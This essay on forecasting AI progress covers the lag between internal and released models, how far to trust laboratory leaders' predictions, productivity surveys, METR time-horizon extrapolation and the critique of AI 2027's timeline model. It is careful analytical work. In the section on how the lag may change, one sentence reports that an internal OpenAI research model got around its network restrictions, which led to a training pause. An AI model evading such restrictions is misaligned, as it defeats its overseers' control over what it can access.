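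The check has errors in both directions. Open-weight developers often train their models on the answers of closed ones, a practice called distillation. This lets them copy a capability without learning the method behind it, so the method may stay secret for longer than the lag in scores suggests. Public benchmarks also understate the lag, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compared them with private benchmarks. A measured lag of four months would then be nearly eight. On the other hand, open-weight developers usually have less compute and worse data, so part of the lag would exist even if the laboratories published everything.

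The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. Epoch's average lag of four months corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure is shorter because it is measured back to when closed models first reached a given score, which leaves out how much higher the newest closed model now scores.

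In 2026, open-weight developers seem to have taken four to eight months to match a newly released capability. Buck concludes from the small gap that the laboratories have few important technical secrets. One reader found this hard to reconcile with their impression that laboratories had kept many secrets from public research. They suggested that distillation might matter more than Buck implied, that open-weight models might be worse than their scores indicate, or that the secrets might not matter much. The scores alone can't show which of these explanations is right.

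### How much progress a lag hides

If capability doubles every d months and outsiders learn of advances L months late, the best hidden model is ahead of the best public one by a factor of 2^(L/d). The table shows this factor for the lags above, using two doubling times for METR's time horizons.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 months (Mythos Preview's evaluations) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
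| 2.5 months (Buck's estimate) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 months (o1) | 5.7 | 2.7 |

Suppose the longest published time horizon is four hours and horizons double every four months. The best model inside a laboratory would then have a horizon of about six hours if the lag is 2.5 months, and about 23 hours if the lag is ten months.

A lag of 2.5 months is small compared with the errors in the measurements. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is more than 11 times the lower end. Test conditions can matter just as much. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks. In that study, the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers let the model use ten million tokens instead of two million. Horizons in the study have doubled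 every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger token allowance had the same effect as about ten months of progress.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but real progress comes in jumps. A 2.5-month lag may hide almost no progress when no laboratory is testing a new model, but in March 2026 it hid Mythos. The factor of 1.5 is an average over such periods, so a forecaster who uses it should widen the range upwards to allow for a jump.

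Many forecasts need no correction for the lag. If laboratories always published 2.5 months late, the public trend would run 2.5 months behind the internal one at the same pace, and extending it would correctly predict what the public will see. Forecasts of what exists inside a laboratory do need the correction, such as a forecast of when some company will first have a model that can do a month-long task. The projected date then moves 2.5 months earlier, whatever the doubling time, which matters much more for a forecast for next spring than for one for 2035.

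### How the lag may change

Competition has generally shortened the lag. After ChatGPT, OpenAI was far enough ahead to hold back GPT-4 for months without losing its position. Buck thinks it would lose its position if it did that with a leading model now, because a competitor would release something as good first. In May 2026, he expected employees' advantage to keep shrinking for a while.

He also described how this could reverse. If one company's AI systems speed up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, it has more reason to keep its best model for its own research instead of releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had similarly suggested that a company racing to reach AGI first might gradually reduce what it offers outside. Buck adds that there might also be less gossip, and that a two-month lag would cover much more progress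 if research were moving faster. At a doubling time of one month, a 2.5-month lag would hide a factor of 5.7, as much as a ten-month lag does at a doubling time of four months.

Outsiders could also learn less about a laboratory's newest systems than they did about earlier models, even if the laboratory releases them quickly. Companies increasingly sell finished products, such as research assistants and coding agents, which earn higher margins than access to a model alone. Users of these products see the result but may not know what the underlying model did to produce it.

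Since Buck wrote, the laboratories have held back more models, though for a different reason from the one he expected. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an internal model, which it called Model 2. The company did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been over its predecessor. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If it disclosed internal models only in those reports, a model that entered internal use just after one of them could go unmentioned for up to six months.

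*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) made a larger claim in November, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public could use, but had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, so forecasters can't use the article to estimate how many months public models lag behind unreleased ones. Some of the models' output is public, however. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other proofs.

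For the lead of the best internal model over public ones in late 2026, a central estimate of about four months seems more reasonable than 2.5, with a range from one month to ten. At a doubling time of four months, that lead is a factor of about 2, with a range from 1.2 to 5.7. This estimate is a judgement based on a few cases, and it would be too high if the companies soon released models as strong as the ones they were holding back.

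A growing lag can also make the public trend look like a slowdown. Suppose capability inside the laboratories doubles every four months, and over one year the lag grows from 2.5 months to 8.5. The public then sees only six months of progress in that year. The best released model improves by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8, and outsiders measure a doubling time of eight months, although progress inside the laboratories has not slowed. A shrinking lag has the opposite effect, so some of the acceleration that outsiders measured after GPT-4 may have come from laboratories releasing their models sooner.

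Outsiders who see fewer releases must work out whether progress has slowed or laboratories are withholding more. Development does sometimes pause. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model had got around its network restrictions. But if new data centres keep filling with chips, spending on compute keeps rising and results from unreleased models keep appearing, withholding is the more likely explanation. In that case, forecasters should be slow to lengthen their timelines just because public scores have levelled off.

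## Weighing what laboratory staff and leaders say

If laboratories keep their best models to themselves, outsiders have to rely more on accounts from people who have used them. Staff and executives often discuss AI progress in interviews, on social media and in company documents, but they have a stake in what people believe about it. Forecasters therefore need a consistent way to decide how much a statement should change a forecast.

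### A procedure for insiders' claims

Five checks cover most cases:

1. Find the exact claim in the transcript or document, not in a news story about it. Note what quantity it concerns, whose work it covers, the date, and any "may" or "I think".
2. Work out what the speaker could have seen. Engineers know how their own team works. Chief executives can ask for company-wide figures, but may be quoting them from memory. Neither knows much about competitors.
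3. Ask what the speaker gains if people believe the claim. An admission that costs the company something deserves more weight than a boast.
4. Look up how the speaker's earlier claims of the same kind turned out.
5. See whether the company acts as if the claim were true, especially in how it spends money.

How much a statement should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI writes most of a company's code, and the chief executive then says in an interview that it does. If he would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 and the probability rises only to 27%. If the claim instead appears in a technical document, where the company would make it 90% of the time if true and 10%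 if false, the odds rise by a factor of 9 and the probability rises to 69%.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* draws the same distinction. It trusts specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, because the company has more ways of catching falsehoods there, but it puts little trust in the chief executive's off-the-cuff remarks.

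### Amodei's prediction about code

Those remarks concerned a prediction that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made on 10 March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Asked about jobs, Amodei described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he added, "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions. Fortune (2025) reported the first prediction as 90% of "all the code produced" and, in a picture caption, presented the twelve-month possibility as a definite prediction.

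Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. He could have meant all the code in the world, the code that Anthropic's engineers merge into the company's shared codebase, or everything useful that anyone at Anthropic runs, including scripts used once and thrown away. He had good information only about Anthropic, so his claim deserves the most weight if he meant Anthropic's code. He also had an interest in the answer because Anthropic sells coding tools, and once the six months had passed, he had a further interest in having been right.

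About seven months after the prediction, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. From this exchange and private conversations with Anthropic employees, Redwood Research's author concluded that AI was writing roughly 50% of merged code, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share was probably closer to 90% if throwaway scripts were included.

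If the prediction referred to code written worldwide, it clearly failed. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the true figure would have to be more than twice as high for the prediction to be correct.

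Redwood Research's author takes "three to six months" to imply a median of about four and a half months and roughly a 65% chance of success within six. On the merged-code reading, this gives Amodei a Brier score of 0.42, while someone who had said 30% would have scored 0.09. This is one question, so it counts only moderately against Amodei. The author was more troubled that Amodei had called the prediction true when it wasn't.

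In 2026, laboratory staff gave different estimates of how much code AI writes, depending on who was speaking and what they counted. In January, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's Claude Code product, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that a company spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90%. Cherny had not written any code himself for two months, and Claude wrote about 90% of his product's code, so he may have been generalizing from the part of the company he saw every day. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon also claimed 100%, but only for his own work.

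In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% for May. A footnote explains that company leaders had been saying 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. It calls the lower figure conservative, since Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's contributions. By November the company was reporting more than 90% of merged code. So on this reading Amodei's prediction probably came true, but 14 to 20 months after he made it instead of three to six.

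### Predictions by other leaders

One executive's record is weak evidence of how well others predict. On the forum LessWrong, jessicata collects and grades AI predictions each year, including several from other companies. In 2024 Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. jessicata graded this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would arrive the next year "for sure". This prediction looks likely to be wrong too, since even the top-ranked models fell short in Epoch AI's November trial on its staff's real work.

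OpenAI did better with a more modest claim. In 2025 it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of proofs in 2026, which satisfies the first prediction. The second, if wrong, probably set the date too late, since an Anthropic mathematician has already used Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

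Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. If we use METR's 50% time horizon, he was right by February, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. At an 80% success rate he was wrong, since even an early version of Claude Mythos reached only about three hours. He didn't need inside information to make this forecast. METR's published horizon for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a little over two hours. Extrapolating from that to the end of June 2026 gives about 7 hours if horizons double every seven months and about 15 if they double every four.

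Some predictions are specific but still hard for outsiders to check. Mark Zuckerberg guessed in 2025 that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents, but only Meta has the figures needed to check this.

Collections like this one contain a disproportionate number of bold predictions. jessicata found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress, but warned that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Suppose a hundred laboratory employees have median dates for AGI spread evenly from 2027 to 2046. The five who say 2027 will get most of the press coverage. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, a reader may conclude that insiders exaggerate, although the typical employee had said 2036. A fairer test would be to choose the people first, then grade everything they had predicted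 over a set period.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In recommendations to the US government in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It said these systems would match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every digital interface that people use, reason autonomously through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and interface with the physical world.

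One reader of jessicata's list pointed out that this is easy to misread. Anthropic predicted the ability to do what a laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not Nobel-winning discoveries, which take years. Amodei, the company's chief executive, was also more cautious in person. That same month he told the Council on Foreign Relations that models as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields were two, three or maybe four years away, and said he was 70% or 80% confident. The company's official date falls at or before the start of that range, which runs from March 2027 to March 2029.

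By the end of November 2026, the evidence was mixed. In mathematics, unreleased models seem to have reached or passed the standard. Nobody has shown the same for most disciplines. METR's tasks are too short to confirm that models can do work lasting days or weeks, and the failures on Epoch's staff tasks count against the prediction. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude still had large gaps in judgement in choosing goals. The deadline has not passed, but the prediction would probably need a generous reading of "most disciplines" to succeed.

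At Davos in January 2026, Amodei also said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This prediction is a better test than his "powerful AI" one because it concerns a single occupation and its deadline is January 2027. He did not say who would judge either prediction, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in declaring success. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". With that margin, a prediction for early 2027 could hardly be proved wrong before 2029.

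### Do insiders deserve extra weight?

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in December 2024 that journalists and policymakers should stop deferring to insiders' predictions. Company leaders had long assured people that larger models would keep getting better. Then, within weeks, three news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, and many insiders changed their story. Ilya Sutskever had promoted scaling at OpenAI when the company needed to raise money. By late 2024 he was running a start-up with far less capital and saying that the age of scaling was over.

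The essay also questions the reasons for trusting insiders. It accepts that they see the results of unreleased models, but argues that this puts them at most a few months ahead, which matters little in a three-year forecast. It maintains that universities have as much technical expertise as companies, and that crude trend extrapolation does not require much of it. Technical people also tend to neglect the business and social factors that determine how a technology spreads, as the industry's overoptimism about self-driving cars showed. The essay adds that whistleblowers revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures, but were speculating about the dangers much as everyone else was.

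The point about incentives is strong, but the scaling episode also supports the view that insiders know important things that outsiders don't. Staff had seen the disappointing training runs, but their leaders did not disclose them in their public assurances, and outsiders learned of them from the press. This is a reason to distrust executives' speeches, but not to assume that laboratories have nothing to hide. A lead of a few months also matters more in short forecasts. If the best internal models are now about four months ahead of public ones, that lead equals a third of the period covered by a one-year forecast.

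Ignoring leaders would also have made recent forecasts less accurate. In Todd's comparison, leaders' forecasts were only slightly too fast, while every other group's were too slow. Narayanan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best AI agent scored 38% on CORE-Bench, their own test of whether AI can reproduce published research. According to Anthropic, models went from about 20% to nearly the maximum on that benchmark in fifteen months. Optimistic forecasts look more accurate when progress is fast, but a forecaster can't assume that fast progress has ended.

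Another argument for listening to insiders is that their companies stake money on what they say. Sarma and colleagues note that the largest technology firms were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. But Sarma and colleagues give three reasons for caution. The boldest claims often come from the companies that spend the most, so the spending is not independent of the claims. A company may also spend because it fears a rival will build advanced AI first, even if it doubts that anyone will do so soon. And the biggest companies have few other investments as attractive for so much money.

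A company's spending can also be evidence against its leaders' claims. Patel's interview discusses why Anthropic doesn't buy even more computing power if AGI is so close. One innocent explanation is that a company could go bankrupt if it bought enough for the fastest scenario and revenue arrived a year late. Even so, a company that limits its purchases for this reason is planning for a wider range of dates than its leaders' most quoted statements suggest.

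A reasonable compromise is for forecasters to count a leader's forecast as one more expert opinion when taking a median, and to make their own range wide enough to include the leader's date. Precise statements about what a company has already measured deserve more weight than a leader's forecast.

### What staff report about their own productivity

Even honest insiders with no commercial motive can misjudge their own work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have done anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true factor was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. This admission is fairly credible because it goes against the company's interest.

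The best evidence on how far people misjudge their own speed comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

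They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 / 0.8). If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their factor of 4 would fall to about 2.7. This correction is crude because it comes from different people using much weaker tools, but it is better than accepting 4 without correction.

METR's later work found that AI had begun to speed developers up, by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. Randomized trials therefore became less reliable as the tools improved. For now, the true effect probably lies between the trial's estimate and the higher one from the staff poll.

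Staff surveys may be better evidence of changes in productivity than of its level. In Anthropic's surveys, the estimated productivity factor rose from about 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If staff overstate their productivity by the same proportion each time, the error cancels out, and the factor really grew 3.2-fold. The comparison fails if staff also became more enthusiastic about the tools in those months, which is quite possible.

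Counting code exaggerates productivity gains more than asking people does. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A Redwood Research author guessed that engineers would less than double their productivity if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader disagreed and would have been surprised by anything below a factor of four, since good companies still check what they merge. Anthropic's examples partly support the lower guess. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have been done.

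A speedup in coding is also larger than the speedup in research that results from it. If coding takes 40% of the time needed to get a research result and AI makes coding four times faster, the whole project takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of the original time, which makes it about 1.4 times faster. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

Company measurements need the same care as opinions. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what to do next. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, where the models did better only about 20% of the time. Quoting only the first figure would badly overstate Claude's research judgement relative to a person's.

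### Trading on inside information

Prediction markets can reveal what insiders know without relying on their public statements. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, platforms such as Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets provide a useful signal.

OpenAI dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not disclose the trades, so we can't tell whether they concerned a model release.

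The evidence about releases is suggestive but inconclusive. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. They may have belonged to insiders, friends of insiders or lucky guessers.

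In the largest case, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer in May 2026 with using confidential search data to bet on which celebrities would top the company's annual search rankings. The bets were unrelated to AI progress. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) puts his alleged profit at about $1.2 million.

In both the suspected release bets and the Google case, the valuable information was something a company already knew and would soon announce. A sudden price movement in a market on a release date may therefore reflect a leak, and a forecaster with a question about that release should take it seriously, but it is almost no evidence about AI in 2030. The lack of similar trading on distant questions doesn't show that insiders know nothing about them, because a long bet ties up money for years and may never be clearly settled. An employee who was confident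 that AGI would arrive in 2028 could hold on to their shares in the company instead of betting.

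## Turning evidence into a forecast and having it checked

A forecaster who has collected public measurements, allowed for secrecy and discounted insiders' claims still has to turn the evidence into a number. Someone else should then check the forecast for mistakes, because the assumptions that affect it most are often ones the forecaster barely noticed making.

### One forecast worked through

Time horizons make a good first example because METR publishes its results and analysis code. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (29 January 2026) gives a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. It also gives three doubling times, each for a trend starting at a different date.

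Anthropic released its next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every d days, the projection for that date is 320 × 2^(73/d) minutes.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Projection for 5 February 2026 | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 414 minutes | 3.6-fold | June 2027 |
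| 2023 | 130.8 days | 471 minutes | 7-fold | December 2026 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 566 minutes | 17-fold | August 2026 |

METR's later figure for Opus 4.6 was 719 minutes, well above all three. Forecasters have several reasons to be careful about concluding from this that horizons had started doubling every two months.

The projection starts from Opus 4.5 instead of the fitted line, so it starts too high if that model was unusually good for its date. Opus 4.5 was also one of the few points used to fit the 89-day trend, so a forecaster who starts from it and uses that trend counts the same good result twice.

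The starting figure is also very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which includes even the 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The measurements show trends over several years much better than changes over a few months.

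METR also changed its method between the two figures. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that, until 3 March, the fitting procedure included a penalty that made every model's success curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. On the corrected scale, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours and the three projections fall to about 380, 433 and 520 minutes, which makes the forecast look worse.

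The January projection looks far too low or roughly right depending on a handful of tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left them out, its time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 719 minutes to 431. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

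### From three trends to a probability

A forecaster can express all this as a distribution in three steps. Working in doublings is easiest because the errors are roughly symmetrical on that scale.

The forecaster first gives each trend a weight, for example 50% for the middle trend and 25% for each of the other two. The forecaster then estimates how far a measurement might fall from its trend. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 extends about one doubling in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings. The next model's measurement will have a similar error, and two independent errors of 0.5 combine to √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7. The errors are not fully independent, since both models attempt the same tasks, and this lowers the combined error. But progress also comes in jumps, which increase the spread, so 0.7 is a reasonable compromise.

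The third step is to draw a bell curve with that standard deviation around each trend's projection and add the curves together in proportion to their weights. For 5 February, this gives a median of about 475 minutes and an 80% range from about 250 to 900. The forecaster would have given a result of 719 minutes or more about a one in five chance, so it would have been a mild surprise. Anyone who had treated the three projections as the full range would have been wrong.

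Over a whole year the weights matter much more. The same method gives a median of 38 hours for 24 November 2026, with an 80% range from about 16 to 108 hours. The chance of exceeding 40 hours is 47%. It falls to 36% if the forecaster puts 50% of the weight on the slowest trend, 30% on the middle one and 20% on the fastest, and rises to 62% if the slowest and fastest swap weights. The fastest trend ends the year almost five times as high as the slowest, while the middle trend grows by a factor of only about 1.5 during an information lag of 2.5 months. For a forecaster without inside information, choosing the wrong trend may therefore cause a larger error than the lag does.

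There are arguments for extrapolating either the recent pace or the slower earlier one. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes part of the recent growth to laboratories spending more on reinforcement learning, which they can't keep increasing as fast once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who had joined METR, supports the faster pace. It describes forecasts for software engineering that felt much too conservative after a month. The 2019–2025 pace had implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026.

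None of the three trends has to continue, so the one-year range should probably be wider still. The question also needs a rule for a missing result, because METR may measure a model long after its release or skip it altogether, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's tasks can also only measure reliably up to 16 hours, and nearly all of the one-year range lies above that.

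### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing what causes it. This becomes a problem when the causes may change, for example if AI starts to do much of the research that improves AI. Forecasters then need a causal account, which can be a story, a mathematical model or both.

The best-known early story is "What 2026 Looks Like", which Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, though he knew people there and at Anthropic. He wrote it when GPT-3 was the leading language model, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicts the following years one at a time.

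Much of the forecast proved accurate. Kokotajlo anticipated heavy investment in applications built on language models, many of which would not quite work. He expected developers to connect models into elaborate systems that could work through a problem but would have trouble acting on their own. He also foresaw a relative lull in 2024 and a long argument about whether the models really understood anything.

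It is hard to say how much credit this deserves. The story can't be given a Brier score, and readers looking back choose which resemblances to count. Kokotajlo has also said that the predictions seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that the predictions seemed about right. So part of his success may have come from knowing what well-informed people already believed. But he didn't work at a laboratory, and few people were writing such beliefs down in enough detail for anyone to check later.

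### AI 2027 and its timeline model

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left, and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. His co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, so the team combined a former insider's experience with outsiders' judgement. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

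Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative than his 2021 story. The 2027 scenario describes about two years of fairly ordinary progress, after which AI begins to accelerate its own development. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* notes that the scenario's dates were closer to what its authors thought was the most likely course than to their median estimates, which were later.

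A separate timeline model supported those dates. It forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon.

The inputs were an initial horizon of 15 minutes, an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months, and the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland put that final horizon at ten years, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks. The program drew random values for most of the inputs from the ranges each forecaster thought plausible, calculated a date, and repeated this many times to produce a probability distribution over dates.

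The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the trend. In one version, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. In another, which they gave a weight of 40% to 45%, growth is superexponential (faster than exponential), and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The choice makes a large difference. At 2,000 working hours a year, a 15-minute horizon must double about 10 times to reach six weeks and about 16 times to reach ten years. If every doubling took 4.5 months, this would take about 45 and 73 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take about 29 and 37 months, putting the two forecasters' dates only eight months apart.

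The program then accounted for AI speeding up research. In Lifland's version, AI made research on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. In between, the multiplier rose by the same proportion for each unit of progress, so at the halfway point it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. The program averaged this with a factor of 1 for computing power, which AI did not speed up. A calendar month at that point therefore produced about two months' worth of progress, which raised the multiplier further.

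The second version started from a forecast of when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, then added estimates of the time needed to get from benchmark tasks to real work. The AI Futures Project preferred this version, although it relied even more on judgement.

### titotal's objection

The most thorough public criticism came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the equations and code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The central objection is to the superexponential curve and requires only a little algebra.

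Let the first doubling take T months and each later one take r times as long as the one before, where r is less than 1. The time needed for n doublings is

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1) = T(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

As n grows, r^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T / (1 − r), which is 45 months when T = 4.5 months and r = 0.9. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, and that date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold for a superhuman coder.

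If AI in 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need almost 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. According to the formula, those doublings would take 44 months, and the horizon would become infinite one month later. A Reddit user ran the original program with 15 nanoseconds, and it still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for superhuman coders, with a median of 2035.

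titotal accepted that such a curve might be a fair approximation over a short period, but wanted strong evidence for choosing it over others. The forecasters had not explained the figure of 10% or allowed for any uncertainty in it. titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's past data and found almost no difference in how well they fit. For 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

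### The authors' reply and what changed

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects the nanosecond test. The group thinks doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. In its view, titotal should have moved the whole curve to the right instead of lowering it, so that AI reached a 15-minute horizon later but doubled at the original pace from then on.

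They also defend superexponential growth in principle. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit to its horizon, because METR measures a task by how long a person takes. If such an AI is ever built, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They expect growth to speed up earlier than that, because the skills needed for long projects, such as planning and correcting mistakes, are much the same from one project to another. By December 2025 they thought they should have given this kind of growth a probability of more than 45%.

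The reply deals with the nanosecond example but does not give good evidence for the 10% figure. Lifland estimated from his own programming experience how much easier each doubling should become. His answers implied r = 0.93 when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and 0.7 when he compared weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve becomes infinite after 64 months in the first case and 15 in the second. The authors chose a median of 0.92 for their next model and said they were still highly uncertain.

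titotal's second line of attack found an outright mistake. Run backwards, the program implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had sped up algorithmic research by only 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug in the way the program calculated the research multiplier. Fixing it moved the median date for superhuman coders back by about nine months.

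Peter Johnson, another reader, found further problems. All the corrections, together with a few of the authors' own improvements, moved the median in Lifland's version of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a scheme it had set up to reward criticism.

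The authors also accepted that a widely shared graph labelled as their prediction was not an output of their forecasting model. Lifland had meant the graph to give a rough impression, but Kokotajlo and Alexander had plotted a new AI model's result on it and presented the match as weak evidence for the forecast.

titotal and the AI 2027 forecasters still disagree about what such a model is good for. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on it, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters answer that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will change the profession, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* is positive about the substance of the criticism but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a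 match with past data.

Both positions are reasonable, but a change of more than two years in the median matters to someone choosing a three-year degree. Anyone who read only the first version would have thought the forecast much more precise than the work could support.

### The successor model

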